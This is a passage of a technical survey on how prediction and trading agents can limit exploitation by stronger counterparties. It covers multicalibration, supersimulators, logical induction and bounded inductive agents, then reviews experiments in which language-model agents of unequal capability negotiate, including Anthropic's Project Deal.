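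The table's figure for code access allows tests whose size is any fixed power of the length of the predictor's program. Each correction can then raise the predictor's size to a fixed power, so repeated corrections produce the double exponential. A much smaller predictor can pass tests that barely examine the program. For example, a predictor of size proportional to s/ε⁴ is enough if the tests' size grows only like the square root of the program's length. The guarantee assumes that outcomes don't depend on the predictions, so even with full code access it covers counterparties that read the program but not those that also control the outcome.

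Some of the extra computation a predictor needs to pass tests with oracle access is probably unavoidable. Dwork and colleagues divide the cases into parts whose outcomes are the values of increasingly hard functions. A test for one part can check an outcome with little computation by querying the predictor for values of the easier function from the previous part. To pass all of these tests, the predictor has to compute the hardest function, although no test computes it alone. The proof uses the problem of counting cliques, which are groups of points in a network that are all connected to each other. If the known methods for this problem are close to the best possible, no predictor whose size is a fixed polynomial in s and 1/ε can always pass.

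Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors should be able to query a prediction program, because historical predictions alone permit only weaker tests. The same result gives a trading agent a reason to limit the quotes it gives on hypothetical cases.

### Tests larger than the predictor

At the two levels that require less computation, the predictor is larger than the tests it passes. This agrees with the complexity-theoretic regularity lemma, which Luca Trevisan, Madhur Tulsiani and Salil Vadhan proved in 2009. For any function, however complex, and any size s, the lemma gives a simulator of size proportional to s/ε² that no test of size s can distinguish from the function with an advantage above ε. A weaker agent instead needs a small predictor that passes larger tests.

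Three arguments suggest that this is impossible. Trevisan and colleagues gave two of them, one of which uses hash functions, simple formulas whose outputs look random. Suppose the agent's predictor has size s′ and the outcomes come from a hash function chosen at random from a suitable family. The outputs are random enough that any one circuit of size s′ is extremely unlikely to correlate with them by more than 1/10, and there are few enough such circuits that probably none of them does. But a circuit of size about n · s′, where n is the number of bits in a case, can compute the hash function exactly. A counterparty with such a circuit knows every outcome and earns at least about 0.4 per share. This resembles the hard-bit bet, but the proof does not rely on an unproved assumption about factoring.

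Their other example uses randomness extractors, which turn partly random data into nearly perfect random bits. Yi-Hsiu Chen, Kai-Min Chung and Jyun-Jie Liao gave the third argument in 2018. It covers simulators that call the tests without exploiting how they work inside. Such a simulator has to make on the order of 1/ε² calls, which makes it larger than any single test.

#### Supersimulators

Dwork and Tankala (2025) avoid all three arguments in *Supersimulators*. They prove that for every function of n bits, every power k and every error ε, there is a size s such that some predictor of size s withstands all tests of size up to s^k. The size s may depend on the function, but it has an upper limit that depends only on n, k and ε. They observe that this was already implicit in the earlier construction for code access, where a test that reads the predictor's program has to be larger than the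 predictor.

This does not contradict the hash function example, where the predictor's size is fixed first and a function slightly too hard for it is chosen afterwards. Here the function is fixed first, so a predictor somewhat larger than s′ could compute the hash function exactly, and no test of any size could then beat it.

The proof repeats the correction argument with a growing class of tests. At each stage, the agent checks its current predictor, of size s, against all tests of size up to s^k. If none of them distinguishes the predictor from the truth by more than ε, the predictor is a supersimulator. If one does, the agent adds it to the predictor. Each addition lowers the average squared distance from the truth by at least a fixed amount, so the process must end with a supersimulator after a limited number of stages. *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability*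 (Dwork and Tankala, 2026) gives a short proof of this kind and uses the result to characterize which properties of a function an efficient program can test from a few examples.

#### Why this is not a practical shield

The size limit is far too large to help a real agent. Dwork and Tankala give the example of k = 100 and ε = 0.1, where s can be anywhere between n and n^(10^300). If a case has 100 bits, a single correction could increase the predictor's size from 100 gates to 100^100, or 10^200, gates. A table listing the correct price for every possible case would pass every test with only 2^100 entries, about 10^30. The worst-case limit is smaller than such a table only when the description of a case is longer than about 10^303 bits.

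The error is also large for an agent that trades. If ε is 0.1, a counterparty trading one share per case could win 1,000 over 10,000 cases. Halving ε roughly quadruples the number of digits in the exponent of the size limit.

Even if the sizes were manageable, the theorem would guarantee only that a good size exists for the function the agent faces, not that the agent has such a size. A real agent's size is usually fixed before it knows which questions it will have to price, and a counterparty may look for questions that are slightly too hard for it.

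Good sizes may be common in practice, though. Dwork and Tankala point to a 2024 result that training a neural network of a given size to minimize squared error makes it multicalibrated, except at a limited number of sizes. The argument is similar to the one for supersimulators. If a somewhat larger network could find profitable bets, it could also predict noticeably better, and accuracy can improve by that much only a limited number of times as size increases. The result assumes that training finds the best network of its size, which it may not.

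### Cases the counterparty chooses

The guarantees so far assume that cases come from the same fixed distribution the agent learned from. If the counterparty chooses the cases, small flaws can cause large losses. The agent that misprices 1% of cases by 0.5 loses about 50 over 10,000 cases when they arrive at their natural rate, but 5,000 when the counterparty brings only mispriced ones.

Online multicalibration removes the assumption. It uses the calibration game with one addition. In each of the T rounds, the counterparty chooses a case before the agent gives its prediction v. For each group function g(x, v), which weights every round between 0 and 1, the error is

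Σ_v |Σ g(x_t, v)(v − y_t)|

where the inner sum runs over the rounds in which the agent predicted v. The multicalibration error is the largest such error over all groups in the class.

Existing algorithms keep this error to about T^(2/3)√(log |G|), ignoring smaller factors, where |G| is the number of groups. Because this bound depends on |G| only through its logarithm, an agent can protect itself on a very large number of groups.

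The rate T^(2/3) comes from the same trade-off between rounding and chance as Hart's bound for ordinary calibration. Later work beat Hart's bound slightly by making errors cancel. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that no such improvement is possible for multicalibration in general, even with only three groups.

In the proof, the case description x given to the agent in each round is the true probability. These probabilities cycle through about T^(1/3) evenly spaced values between 1/4 and 3/4. The three groups are the rounds in which the agent predicts well above x, well below x, or close to x, where "well" means by at least about T^(−1/3). An agent that often predicts well above or below x adds an error of at least about T^(−1/3) in each of those rounds, or about T^(2/3) in total. If it usually predicts close to x, each value comes up in about T^(2/3) rounds,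 so chance alone produces an error of about √(T^(2/3)) = T^(1/3) at each of the T^(1/3) values, again about T^(2/3) in total.

The agent therefore can't offset an earlier error by saying 0.7 when it knows the probability is 0.65. A counterparty that also knows the probability would sell at 0.7.

The difficulty in this example comes from groups that depend on the agent's own predictions. With a small, fixed number of groups that depend only on the case, the agent can run a separate calibrated forecaster for every combination of groups. Three yes-or-no groups need at most eight forecasters, and the error then shrinks as fast as in ordinary calibration. But if the number of groups grows like the cube of log T, the lower bound is again about T^(2/3), even if the groups depend only on the case.

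#### A bound for a list of staking rules

The multicalibration error overstates what a real counterparty can win, because it is calculated as if the counterparty could choose after the last round whether to have bought or sold at each price. A counterparty that follows a staking rule must commit to it in advance. An agent can do better against a list of N such rules by combining two methods from earlier sections.

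*Non-asymptotic calibration and resolution* extends defensive forecasting to cases with descriptions. The agent can apply this to an imaginary bettor that mixes all N rules, using exponential weights to favor those that have earned the most. If every rule's stakes change smoothly with the price, the mixture never gains. By the regret bound for exponential weights, the best single rule can therefore earn at most

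4√(T ln N)

over T rounds, since each round's profit lies between −1 and 1. With 1,000 rules, this is about 1,050 over 10,000 rounds and 10,500 over a million, or about 0.01 per round.

As long as the counterparty's trades follow a rule on the list, the limit holds no matter which cases and outcomes it chooses or how much it can compute. In each round, the agent only has to evaluate the N rules at a few dozen prices. The traders in logical induction are a similar list of rules for betting on logical claims.

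### Predictions for many decisions

An agent may also use its predictions to make decisions, or pass them on to others who will. These users can have different losses from the same outcome. For example, one traveler might pay ten times as much as another to avoid a late flight. An omnipredictor is a single predictor that works for all of them. Each user who acts as if the predictions were correct does nearly as well, by that user's own measure of loss, as the best decision rule in some comparison class. *Omnipredictors* (2021) introduced the concept and showed that multicalibration is enough to achieve it.

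The reason is again a bet. Let ℓ(a, y) be a user's loss, between 0 and 1, from action a when the outcome is y, and let c(x) be a rule in the comparison class. The rule's real average loss differs from the loss that the predictions imply by

E[(ℓ(c(x), 1) − ℓ(c(x), 0))(y − p)]

This is the expected profit of a staking rule, so multicalibration over a class that contains such rules keeps it within ε. The same bound holds for the user's own choices. Since the user picks the best action according to the predictions, the user's implied loss is no higher than c's, so the user's real loss can exceed c's by at most 2ε. *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* (2026) proves the same factor of two for online predictions with any number of possible outcomes, and shows how to turn efficient online learning algorithms into efficient omnipredictors.

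Omniprediction needs less than full multicalibration. The stakes for c depend only on the case, and the stakes for the user's choices depend only on the prediction. An agent that is multiaccurate and calibrated overall therefore satisfies both conditions. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) gives an efficient algorithm for achieving multiaccuracy and overall calibration together, provided the agent has a weak agnostic learner. *Agnostic Learning by Imitating* (2026) achieves omniprediction in about 1/ε² rounds using only a procedure that finds violations of multiaccuracy.

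Predictions can be good enough to guide decisions but unsafe to use as trading prices. The original prices in the flight example were calibrated overall and accurate at each airport. Suppose a late flight costs a traveler 1, which the traveler can avoid by paying 0.5 in advance. A traveler who pays whenever the price is 0.6 has an average cost of 0.45, compared with 0.5 under any rule based only on the airport. Yet an agent that traded at those prices would lose 0.2 per flight to a counterparty that looked at both the airport and the price. With the corrected prices, the traveler's average cost falls to 0.40 and the counterparty's profit disappears.

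Online predictions can also protect users from optimizers, because low swap regret keeps an optimizer close to its Stackelberg value. *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Hu and Wu that one sequence of predictions about a yes-or-no outcome can keep total swap regret to about √T for every user at once. No method can keep full calibration error that low. *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (2026) describes a newer result that combines this with omniprediction, so that the user's swap regret also grows like √T when the comparison includes a class of rules that use the case description, provided those rules give only finitely many predictions.

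## Logical induction and bounded inductive rationality

An agent with a finite list of staking rules can limit what any rule on the list earns. Logical induction extends this idea to an infinite list of every betting program that runs in polynomial time, and to every claim that a formal language can express. As a result, the agent's computation is slow and the limit on its losses is too large to be useful.

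### Prices for mathematical claims

In the framework of Garrabrant and colleagues, the agent posts a price each day for every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. A share in a sentence pays 1 if the sentence is true. A slow deductive process outputs a growing list of theorems. By day n, for example, the list might include every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.

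A trader is a program that writes buy and sell orders each day, and it is efficient if its running time on day n is polynomial in n. As before, a trader exploits the agent if the trader's possible net worth, across all assignments of true and false consistent with the published theorems, is bounded below but not above. An agent satisfies the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficient trader exploits it. The criterion is a weaker form of de Finetti's condition.

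A trader can profit even if its shares never pay out. Suppose the deductive process will eventually prove "A or B" but will never prove either sentence on its own. A trader buys ten shares in A at 0.2 and ten in B at 0.3, for 5 in total. Once "A or B" is proved, the shares are together worth at least 10 under every truth assignment consistent with the proofs so far.

A trader's orders must be a continuous function of the day's prices. As in defensive forecasting, this guarantees the agent can find a price at which the trader can't gain, even for a share that pays 1 if its own price is below 0.5.

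### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one. On each day n, their algorithm does the following:

1. Take the first n traders on a list of all efficient traders. The list pairs every program with every polynomial time limit, and a program that exceeds its limit places no orders.
2. Make a copy of each trader for every whole-number budget b. Scale down a copy's orders if they could bring its total losses above b under some remaining assignment.
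3. Add the copies' orders together to form one trading firm, giving the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b).
4. Post prices at which the firm's orders gain at most 2^(−n), whichever sentences are true.

There are infinitely many budgets, but those above a certain size have no effect on a given day, so the algorithm can compute the firm's orders in finite time.

Step 4 uses an adjustment that raises the price of every sentence the firm wants to buy and lowers the price of every sentence it wants to sell, while keeping all prices between 0 and 1. Since the orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point, which is a set of prices that the adjustment leaves unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys only at 1 and sells only at 0, so it can't gain. The algorithm tries one set of fractional prices after another until it finds one that is close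 enough.

Over all days, the firm gains less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is 1. No copy can lose more than its budget, so the copies' weighted losses never exceed 2. If the copy of trader k with budget b gains G, the firm gains at least 2^(−k−b)G − 2, so G must be less than 3 × 2^(k+b). Every copy's gain is therefore bounded, and no efficient trader exploits the agent.

### Patterns that the prices must learn

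*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter version of the same work, explains intuitively why such an agent reasons well. If the agent's prices never reflected a pattern that an efficient program could find, a trader could use the pattern to exploit the agent.

For example, suppose the price of a sentence kept swinging between 0.4 and 0.6. A trader that never held more than one share could buy at 0.4 and sell at 0.6, gaining 0.2 each time. Every price must therefore converge. Similar traders force the limiting prices to be coherent, with every theorem at 1 and every refutable sentence at 0. Sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute have limiting prices strictly between 0 and 1.

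An agent could easily achieve coherence in the limit for theorems alone by pricing every sentence at 0 until its proof appeared, but a logical inductor also learns before the proofs appear. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. The inductor learns to price the sentence "on input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2" near 1 by day n, even if running the program on that input would take vastly longer. It also learns to price the three possible outputs so that their prices add up to about 1, long before it can tell which output is correct. Traders that rely only on this logical relationship can't keep making money from it.

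When no efficient pattern exists, the agent's prices match frequencies. Its price for "this digit is a 7" converges to 0.1 for very remote digits of π, provided that no efficient rule can pick out digits that are 7 more or less than a tenth of the time. If the price kept falling below 0.09, a trader could repeatedly buy a share below that price, waiting for each share to resolve before buying the next. About a tenth of the shares would pay 1, so the trader would gain at least 0.01 per share on average, with only one share at risk at a time.

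The agent is calibrated in the sense that about 80% of the sentences it prices near 0.8 are true in the long run, provided that this fraction converges. The fraction can fail to converge. Suppose the sentences come in blocks, each ten times as long as the last, and a remote digit of π determines whether the sentences in a block are all true or all false. The right price for every sentence is 0.5, but whenever a block ends, at least 90% of the sentences so far share that block's truth value. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the bias disappears over bets spaced far enough apart for an efficient program to work out each result before the next bet.

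### Running time and early losses

Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm's running time "abysmal". For each set of prices it tries, the algorithm has to check the firm's gain under every assignment of truth values to the sentences the firm trades. They present the algorithm as an ideal for practical methods to approximate. A designer can also shorten the list of traders, for example to those that run in n² steps. The agent then runs faster but misses more patterns.

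No program can compute how long convergence takes, either. Suppose one could name, for any theorem and any margin, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of 1. It could then test whether a given sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while also checking whether the price ever falls outside some margin after the day named for that margin. One of these searches would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable sentence settles below 1. But no program can decide which sentences of arithmetic are theorems, so no such program can exist.

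The criterion sets no limit on early losses. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a logical inductor would still be a logical inductor if it set every price to 0 on day 23 and sold true claims for nothing. Their algorithm has the ceiling of 3 × 2^(k+b) derived above, but this is about 4 × 10^33 for the hundredth trader on the list with a budget of 10, and a program 100 bits long might be near position 2^100 on that list. By comparison, exponential weights with 1,000 strategies and full feedback keeps expected regret below about 526 over 10,000 rounds.

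### A trader with time to run the market

A trader that can run the agent's algorithm can exploit the agent. Suppose a new share is issued each day that pays 1 if its own price that day is below 0.5. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the agent's prices for such shares converge to 0.5. The prices end up so close to 0.5 that no efficient trader can predict which side they will fall on well enough to exploit the agent. A trader with more time can compute the exact price in advance. It buys if the price will be below 0.5 and sells otherwise, gaining about 0.5 either way. If it waits for each share to resolve before trading again, its risk stays limited while its profit grows forever. This trader also obeys the continuity rule, because it fixes the size of its order before the market opens.

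It follows that no polynomial-time program can compute a logical inductor's prices, because this trader would then be efficient and would exploit the agent. The protection therefore covers only traders that compute less than the agent does.

A stronger counterparty can profit from bets on ordinary claims as well as on unusual ones about the agent's own prices. For example, if the counterparty has time to compute distant binary digits of π that the agent can only price near 0.5, it wins about 0.5 per share.

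On a real exchange, a counterparty might not need extra computing power to exploit claims about prices. It could read the exact posted price and then trade on it, which the continuity rule forbids. An agent that posts exact prices should therefore decline bets on those prices.

### From beliefs to decisions

A logical inductor sets prices but does not choose actions. Oesterheld and colleagues explain why it can't be made to choose simply by picking the option with the highest expected payoff according to its prices. The prices would have to reflect what would happen if the agent took an option it does not take, a problem Scott Garrabrant raised in 2017. Making the agent occasionally choose at random avoids the problem, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't think a theory of rationality should require that.

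They propose boundedly rational inductive agents instead. In each round, the agent picks one of several options, states an estimate of its reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent must meet two requirements:

- **No overestimation:** in the long run, the agent's average estimate must not exceed its average reward.
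- **Hypothesis coverage:** if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation in some rounds. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of its promises by a total that grows without limit.

Promises let the agent judge hypotheses that it has tested on different problems. Suppose the agent picks a number from a list each round and receives it as its reward. If it tested the rule "take the largest" only on lists of small numbers, and a worse rule only on lists of large ones, the worse rule would have the higher average reward. But "take the largest" can promise exactly the reward it will earn each time and never fall short, so the agent has no grounds for rejecting it.

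#### Betting on digits of π

Suppose that in round t, one option pays the 2^t-th binary digit of π and the other pays a known amount, which alternates between 0.6 and 0.3. One hypothesis always recommends the option with the known amount and promises that amount. That option always pays the promised amount, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often, and the agent's estimate must eventually be at least the known amount.

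Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, its tests of this hypothesis yield 0.5 on average, which is more than promised, so the agent has to stop rejecting it. The same is true of promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. The agent's estimates must therefore approach at least 0.6 in half of the rounds and 0.5 in the other half, an average of 0.55. Since it may not overestimate, it must also earn 0.55 on average. Without predicting the digits, it can do that only if, in nearly every round, it takes the known amount when that amount is 0.6 and the digit when the known amount is 0.3.

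#### The Simplified Adversarial Offer

In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, an agent chooses between a certain reward of 1/2 and an option that gives 1 only if the agent's program picks the certain 1/2. A hypothesis that recommends the certain option and predicts a reward of 1/2 is always correct, so the agent's estimate of its own reward must eventually be at least 1/2. The other option gives 0 whenever the agent takes it, so the agent's rewards can match its estimates only if it takes the certain 1/2 in almost every round.

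An agent that chooses deterministically can't have low regret here, because the option it rejects always gives a reward at least 1/2 higher than the one it takes. Oesterheld and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring only the rewards that the agent receives.

They also argue that low regret can be the wrong goal even for an agent that randomizes. Suppose a counterparty knows the probability p that the agent will take option 1. It sets option 1's payoff at 1/4 + p/2 and option 2's payoff p/4 higher. An agent that always takes option 1 receives 3/4 per round and has a regret of 1/4 per round. An agent that always takes option 2 has no regret but receives only 1/4 per round, so minimizing regret would minimize the agent's reward.

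### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and collects the reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so one that has run out can eventually bid again. In their example, hypothesis i receives 1/(n·i²) in round n.

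Their proof shows that the agent's estimates can't exceed its rewards by more than the total allowance, which is about 16 over 10,000 rounds. This limits the agent's loss in the hard-bit bet with sealed orders if we add 0.5 to every payoff, so that declining pays 0.5, and put "always decline, promise 0.5" first on the list of hypotheses. After the first round, this hypothesis can always bid 0.5, so the agent's estimate never falls below that. The agent's total loss over 10,000 rounds is then at most about 17, even if the counterparty can factor any number and run the agent's program. The bound for exponential weights was 167.

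The tradeoff is that the agent takes longer to learn to profit from weaker counterparties. A hypothesis that recommends accepting every order can't win an auction until its accumulated allowance exceeds 0.5. That takes about 150,000 rounds if the hypothesis is fifth on the list and about 3 × 10^21 if it is tenth. A larger allowance would shorten the wait but raise the limit on losses.

Like a logical inductor, the agent needs more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. A hypothesis that could run the agent's program would recommend an option the agent was not going to choose and promise a reward of 1. The agent would then never test that hypothesis, which violates the coverage requirement. But the agent's running time only has to exceed that of its hypotheses by a factor that can grow as slowly as the designer likes.

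### Long-run safety and play between agents

The protection in the hard-bit bet is an example of a general theorem. Suppose every decision includes an option with a guaranteed minimum reward, and efficient programs can identify both the option and the minimum. Then the agent's long-run average reward is at least the average of those minimums. The agent therefore doesn't lose money to Dutch books on average in the long run if it can always decline. This holds whatever the counterparty can compute, because a stronger counterparty can't reduce the payoff from declining. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified criterion could also make the agent's beliefs coherent.

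The theorem helps little when no option is safe. In matching pennies, neither move guarantees more than the worst possible payoff. The agent can defend itself by randomizing, but the criterion does not require this.

When two of these agents play each other, each earns at least what it could guarantee itself with a single fixed move. In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, that is 1 per round. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that almost any mix of outcomes that gives both players more than this can arise between suitable agents. In their construction, an agent tests a hypothesis that predicts a high payoff for defecting only in rounds when the other player makes the most damaging move. The agent then receives only 1, so it trusts the hypothesis less.

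Two such agents can therefore learn to cooperate and get about 3 each. But the theorem also allows much less equal outcomes, so meeting the criterion doesn't ensure that an agent gets a good bargain. One agent might cooperate in every round while the other cooperates in only 34% of them, for average payoffs of 1.02 and 4.32.

The criterion is also myopic, since it judges each choice only by that round's reward. The agent therefore learns to defect against a tit-for-tat opponent and misses the rewards of steady cooperation, like the no-regret agent in the earlier example. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that an auction in which hypotheses bid on combinations of decisions could let the agent plan across rounds.

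## What happens when language-model agents of unequal strength bargain

Language-model agents don't follow exponential weights or any other procedure with a proven bound, so researchers have to test by experiment how they fare against stronger counterparties. In most of these experiments the agents bargain, and researchers measure exploitation by how far an agent's price or share falls short of what a stronger agent would have obtained in the same position, or of some standard of a fair split. This measure is looser than counting earnings above the Stackelberg value, which would be very hard to compute for a conversation in ordinary language.

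### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market for real goods that the company ran in December 2025. Sixty-nine employees in its San Francisco office volunteered, and each received $100 to spend. Anthropic's model Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. A Claude agent then posted items, made offers and closed deals for each of them in a Slack channel, without consulting them again.

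Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Participants exchanged their goods according to one of the all-Opus markets, in which the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The participants learned which market counted only after completing a survey about all four.

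For the same item, an Opus seller earned $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are about 13% and 12% of the mean price of $20.05. The estimates are imprecise, with reported p-values of 0.030 and 0.015 implying 95% ranges of roughly $0.30 to $5.10 and $0.50 to $4.40. In one case, the same buyer's agent bought the same broken folding bicycle for $65 from an Opus seller and $38 from a Haiku seller.

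Participants with Opus also completed about two more deals each. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on the chance of a sale or on prices, once Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices.

People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 as the midpoint. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. These averages could hide dissatisfaction, because deals unfair in opposite directions cancel out, but other questions gave similar results. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. Satisfaction was 0.2 points higher with Opus on a seven-point scale, though the sample was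 too small to rule out a difference of 0.7.

Anthropic calls the project a pilot. The participants were volunteers from one company trading cheap items with colleagues, and the market wasn't designed to be competitive. Both models came from the same developer. Anthropic assigned the models at random but could not assign the trades, so part of the price difference may come from Opus finding more eager buyers and sellers rather than bargaining better with the same ones.

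### Wider gaps in simulated markets

Simulations can pair models that are much further apart in strength. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over 50 products from a list of 100 electronic devices, vehicles and properties. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which the researchers had estimated with a language model. The buyer's budget ranged from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price. Every model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, and each negotiation could last up to 30 rounds.

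To measure the effect of unequal strength, the study used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong agent and three older or smaller models as the weak ones. The table covers the 39 negotiations that all seven pairings completed.

| Buyer | Seller | Average discount from retail | Change in average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | (baseline) |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2% |
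| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | +2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | −8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −7% |

Weak sellers lost far more than weak buyers, probably in part because both sides knew the retail price. Even two strong agents settled only 6% below it, so a weak buyer had little to lose unless it paid more than retail. The 14% is a fall in the price the buyer paid, although Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes it as lost profit. The seller's costs stayed the same, so its profit fell by a larger percentage. Expensive properties also dominate these averages, which are around $1.4 million.

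Some buyers paid more than the retail price, mostly when they had large budgets. Often the seller had asked for the buyer's budget and the buyer had revealed it, despite instructions to avoid doing so. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in about 12% of cases as a buyer and sold below cost in about 8% as a seller. The corresponding figures for DeepSeek-R1 were 1.7% and 0.5%.

In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for a general relationship between capability and exploitation. They ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models, in groups of up to ten agents. The agents divided items, bargained over the terms of a treaty or decided which shared projects to fund. The researchers measured capability mainly by a model's rating on LMArena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one.

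As capability rose, the agents produced larger joint gains, but the stronger ones also extracted more from the weaker ones. The shift from fair to exploitative play occurred among the models then at the frontier. Together, these trends can leave a weaker agent either better or worse off. Suppose two equal agents would split a gain of 10, getting 5 each. If a stronger counterparty raises the total to 14 and takes 8, the weaker agent gets 6 instead of 5. If the total rises only to 12 and the counterparty still takes 8, the weaker agent gets 4. Zhang and colleagues conclude that replacing one side's agent with a more capable one may leave someone worse off.

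Treaty bargaining was more consistently robust to differences in capability than the other two games. That ranking is tentative, because an earlier thesis version of the paper, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), found the strongest signs of exploitation in item allocation and treaty bargaining. The thesis compared shares in those two games with the Nash bargaining solution, the agreement that maximizes the product of both sides' gains over having no deal. In the paper, more capability did not always bring better results when competition was high.

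### Knowing what the other side wants

A stronger agent might win by working out its counterparty's priorities and exploiting them. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested this by giving agents the information directly. Two copies of Qwen3-235B, each with its own randomly chosen preferences, negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including the price, color, warranty and delivery date. In some conditions, one side also saw a ranked summary of what the other valued. Scores ran from 0 for walking away to 1 for an agent's ideal contract.

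Informing the seller raised the buyer's average score by 0.069 compared with games in which neither side had the information, while the seller's average fell by 0.044. With 100 trials in each condition, the buyer's gain is more than three standard errors from zero, but the seller's loss is less than two, so the loss could be due to chance.

The seller correctly identified the buyer's priorities in its written reasoning, but used them mainly to decide what to concede, without demanding anything comparable in return. Requiring both agents to name a concession and a demand before every offer didn't make the final agreements more efficient. Cosentino and colleagues repeated the experiments with DeepSeek-R1. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may make better use of such knowledge.

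*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) found a similar reversal with five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. A buyer and a seller of a cheap good, such as a bag of rice, made simultaneous offers for up to six rounds and traded at the midpoint once the bid met or exceeded the asking price. In some games, one side knew both the buyer's maximum price and the seller's minimum, while the other knew only its own limit. The informed side should in theory have taken most of the surplus, which is the gap between the two limits. Instead, the uninformed side took 58% to 70%.

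Miceli-Barone and colleagues explain that the uninformed side opened with an ambitious offer and the informed side moved toward it. (One sentence in their paper defines the two conditions the other way around, which would reverse the finding, but the rest of the paper consistently treats the "unaware" side as the uninformed one.)

In *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025), opening offers also predicted final prices. When models bargained with copies of themselves, the rank correlation between the first price and the final price, both measured relative to the two sides' limits, was 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These correlations don't prove that a high opening offer causes a high final price, since sellers chose their own openings and a seller that asks for more may also concede less. If it does, a counterparty could exploit the effect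 by opening with an extreme offer, without computing anything.

### Differences between providers

General capability poorly predicts which agent will win when the agents come from different companies. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a supplier bargained over a quantity and a total payment, and only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. They took turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and delay reduced the value of a deal.

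When two OpenAI models bargained, the more capable one won a larger share of the surplus. GPT-5.2 took 52.3% when it bought from the smaller GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini took 35.2% when it was the buyer, a difference of about 17 percentage points. Swapping roles between flagship models from different companies changed the buyer's share by 7 to 18 points, even though all were highly capable. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max did worst, keeping an average of 27.3% of the surplus when it sold to the other two flagship models.

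The models bargained differently. Google's Gemini 3 Pro opened by claiming 82% to 92% of the surplus, while Qwen3-Max, as a seller, usually responded passively, offering its cost plus a margin. Ríos and colleagues found that a model's strength depended on its role. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the second-best seller of the six models they tested but a weak buyer, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to beat its opponents in both roles.

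A sentence in the agents' instructions could affect the outcome more than the choice of model. Liang and Xu told both agents how patient each side was, meaning how much value a deal lost for that side with each round. In the games between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, the buyer's share was about 67% when it was the patient side and about 26% when the seller was.

Capability did clearly affect reliability. The least capable model from each company accepted deals that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations on average, compared with 0.6% for the middle models and none for the flagships. Most of these deals came from two models that don't write out reasoning before answering. Each model bargained with a copy of itself, so a stronger counterparty did not cause the losses.

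### Capability and computation

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of computing power. Opus and Haiku differ in size but may also differ in training, and a rating based on people's votes measures how much voters like a model's answers. Tests that vary computation more directly give mixed results.

The clearest effect comes from model size. *The Automated but Risky Game* compared six versions of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The larger versions got better prices both as buyers and as sellers, whether they faced each other or DeepSeek-R1. Larger models in a family use more computation both during training and for every word they read or write, so even this test doesn't show whether the extra computation helps during training or during bargaining.

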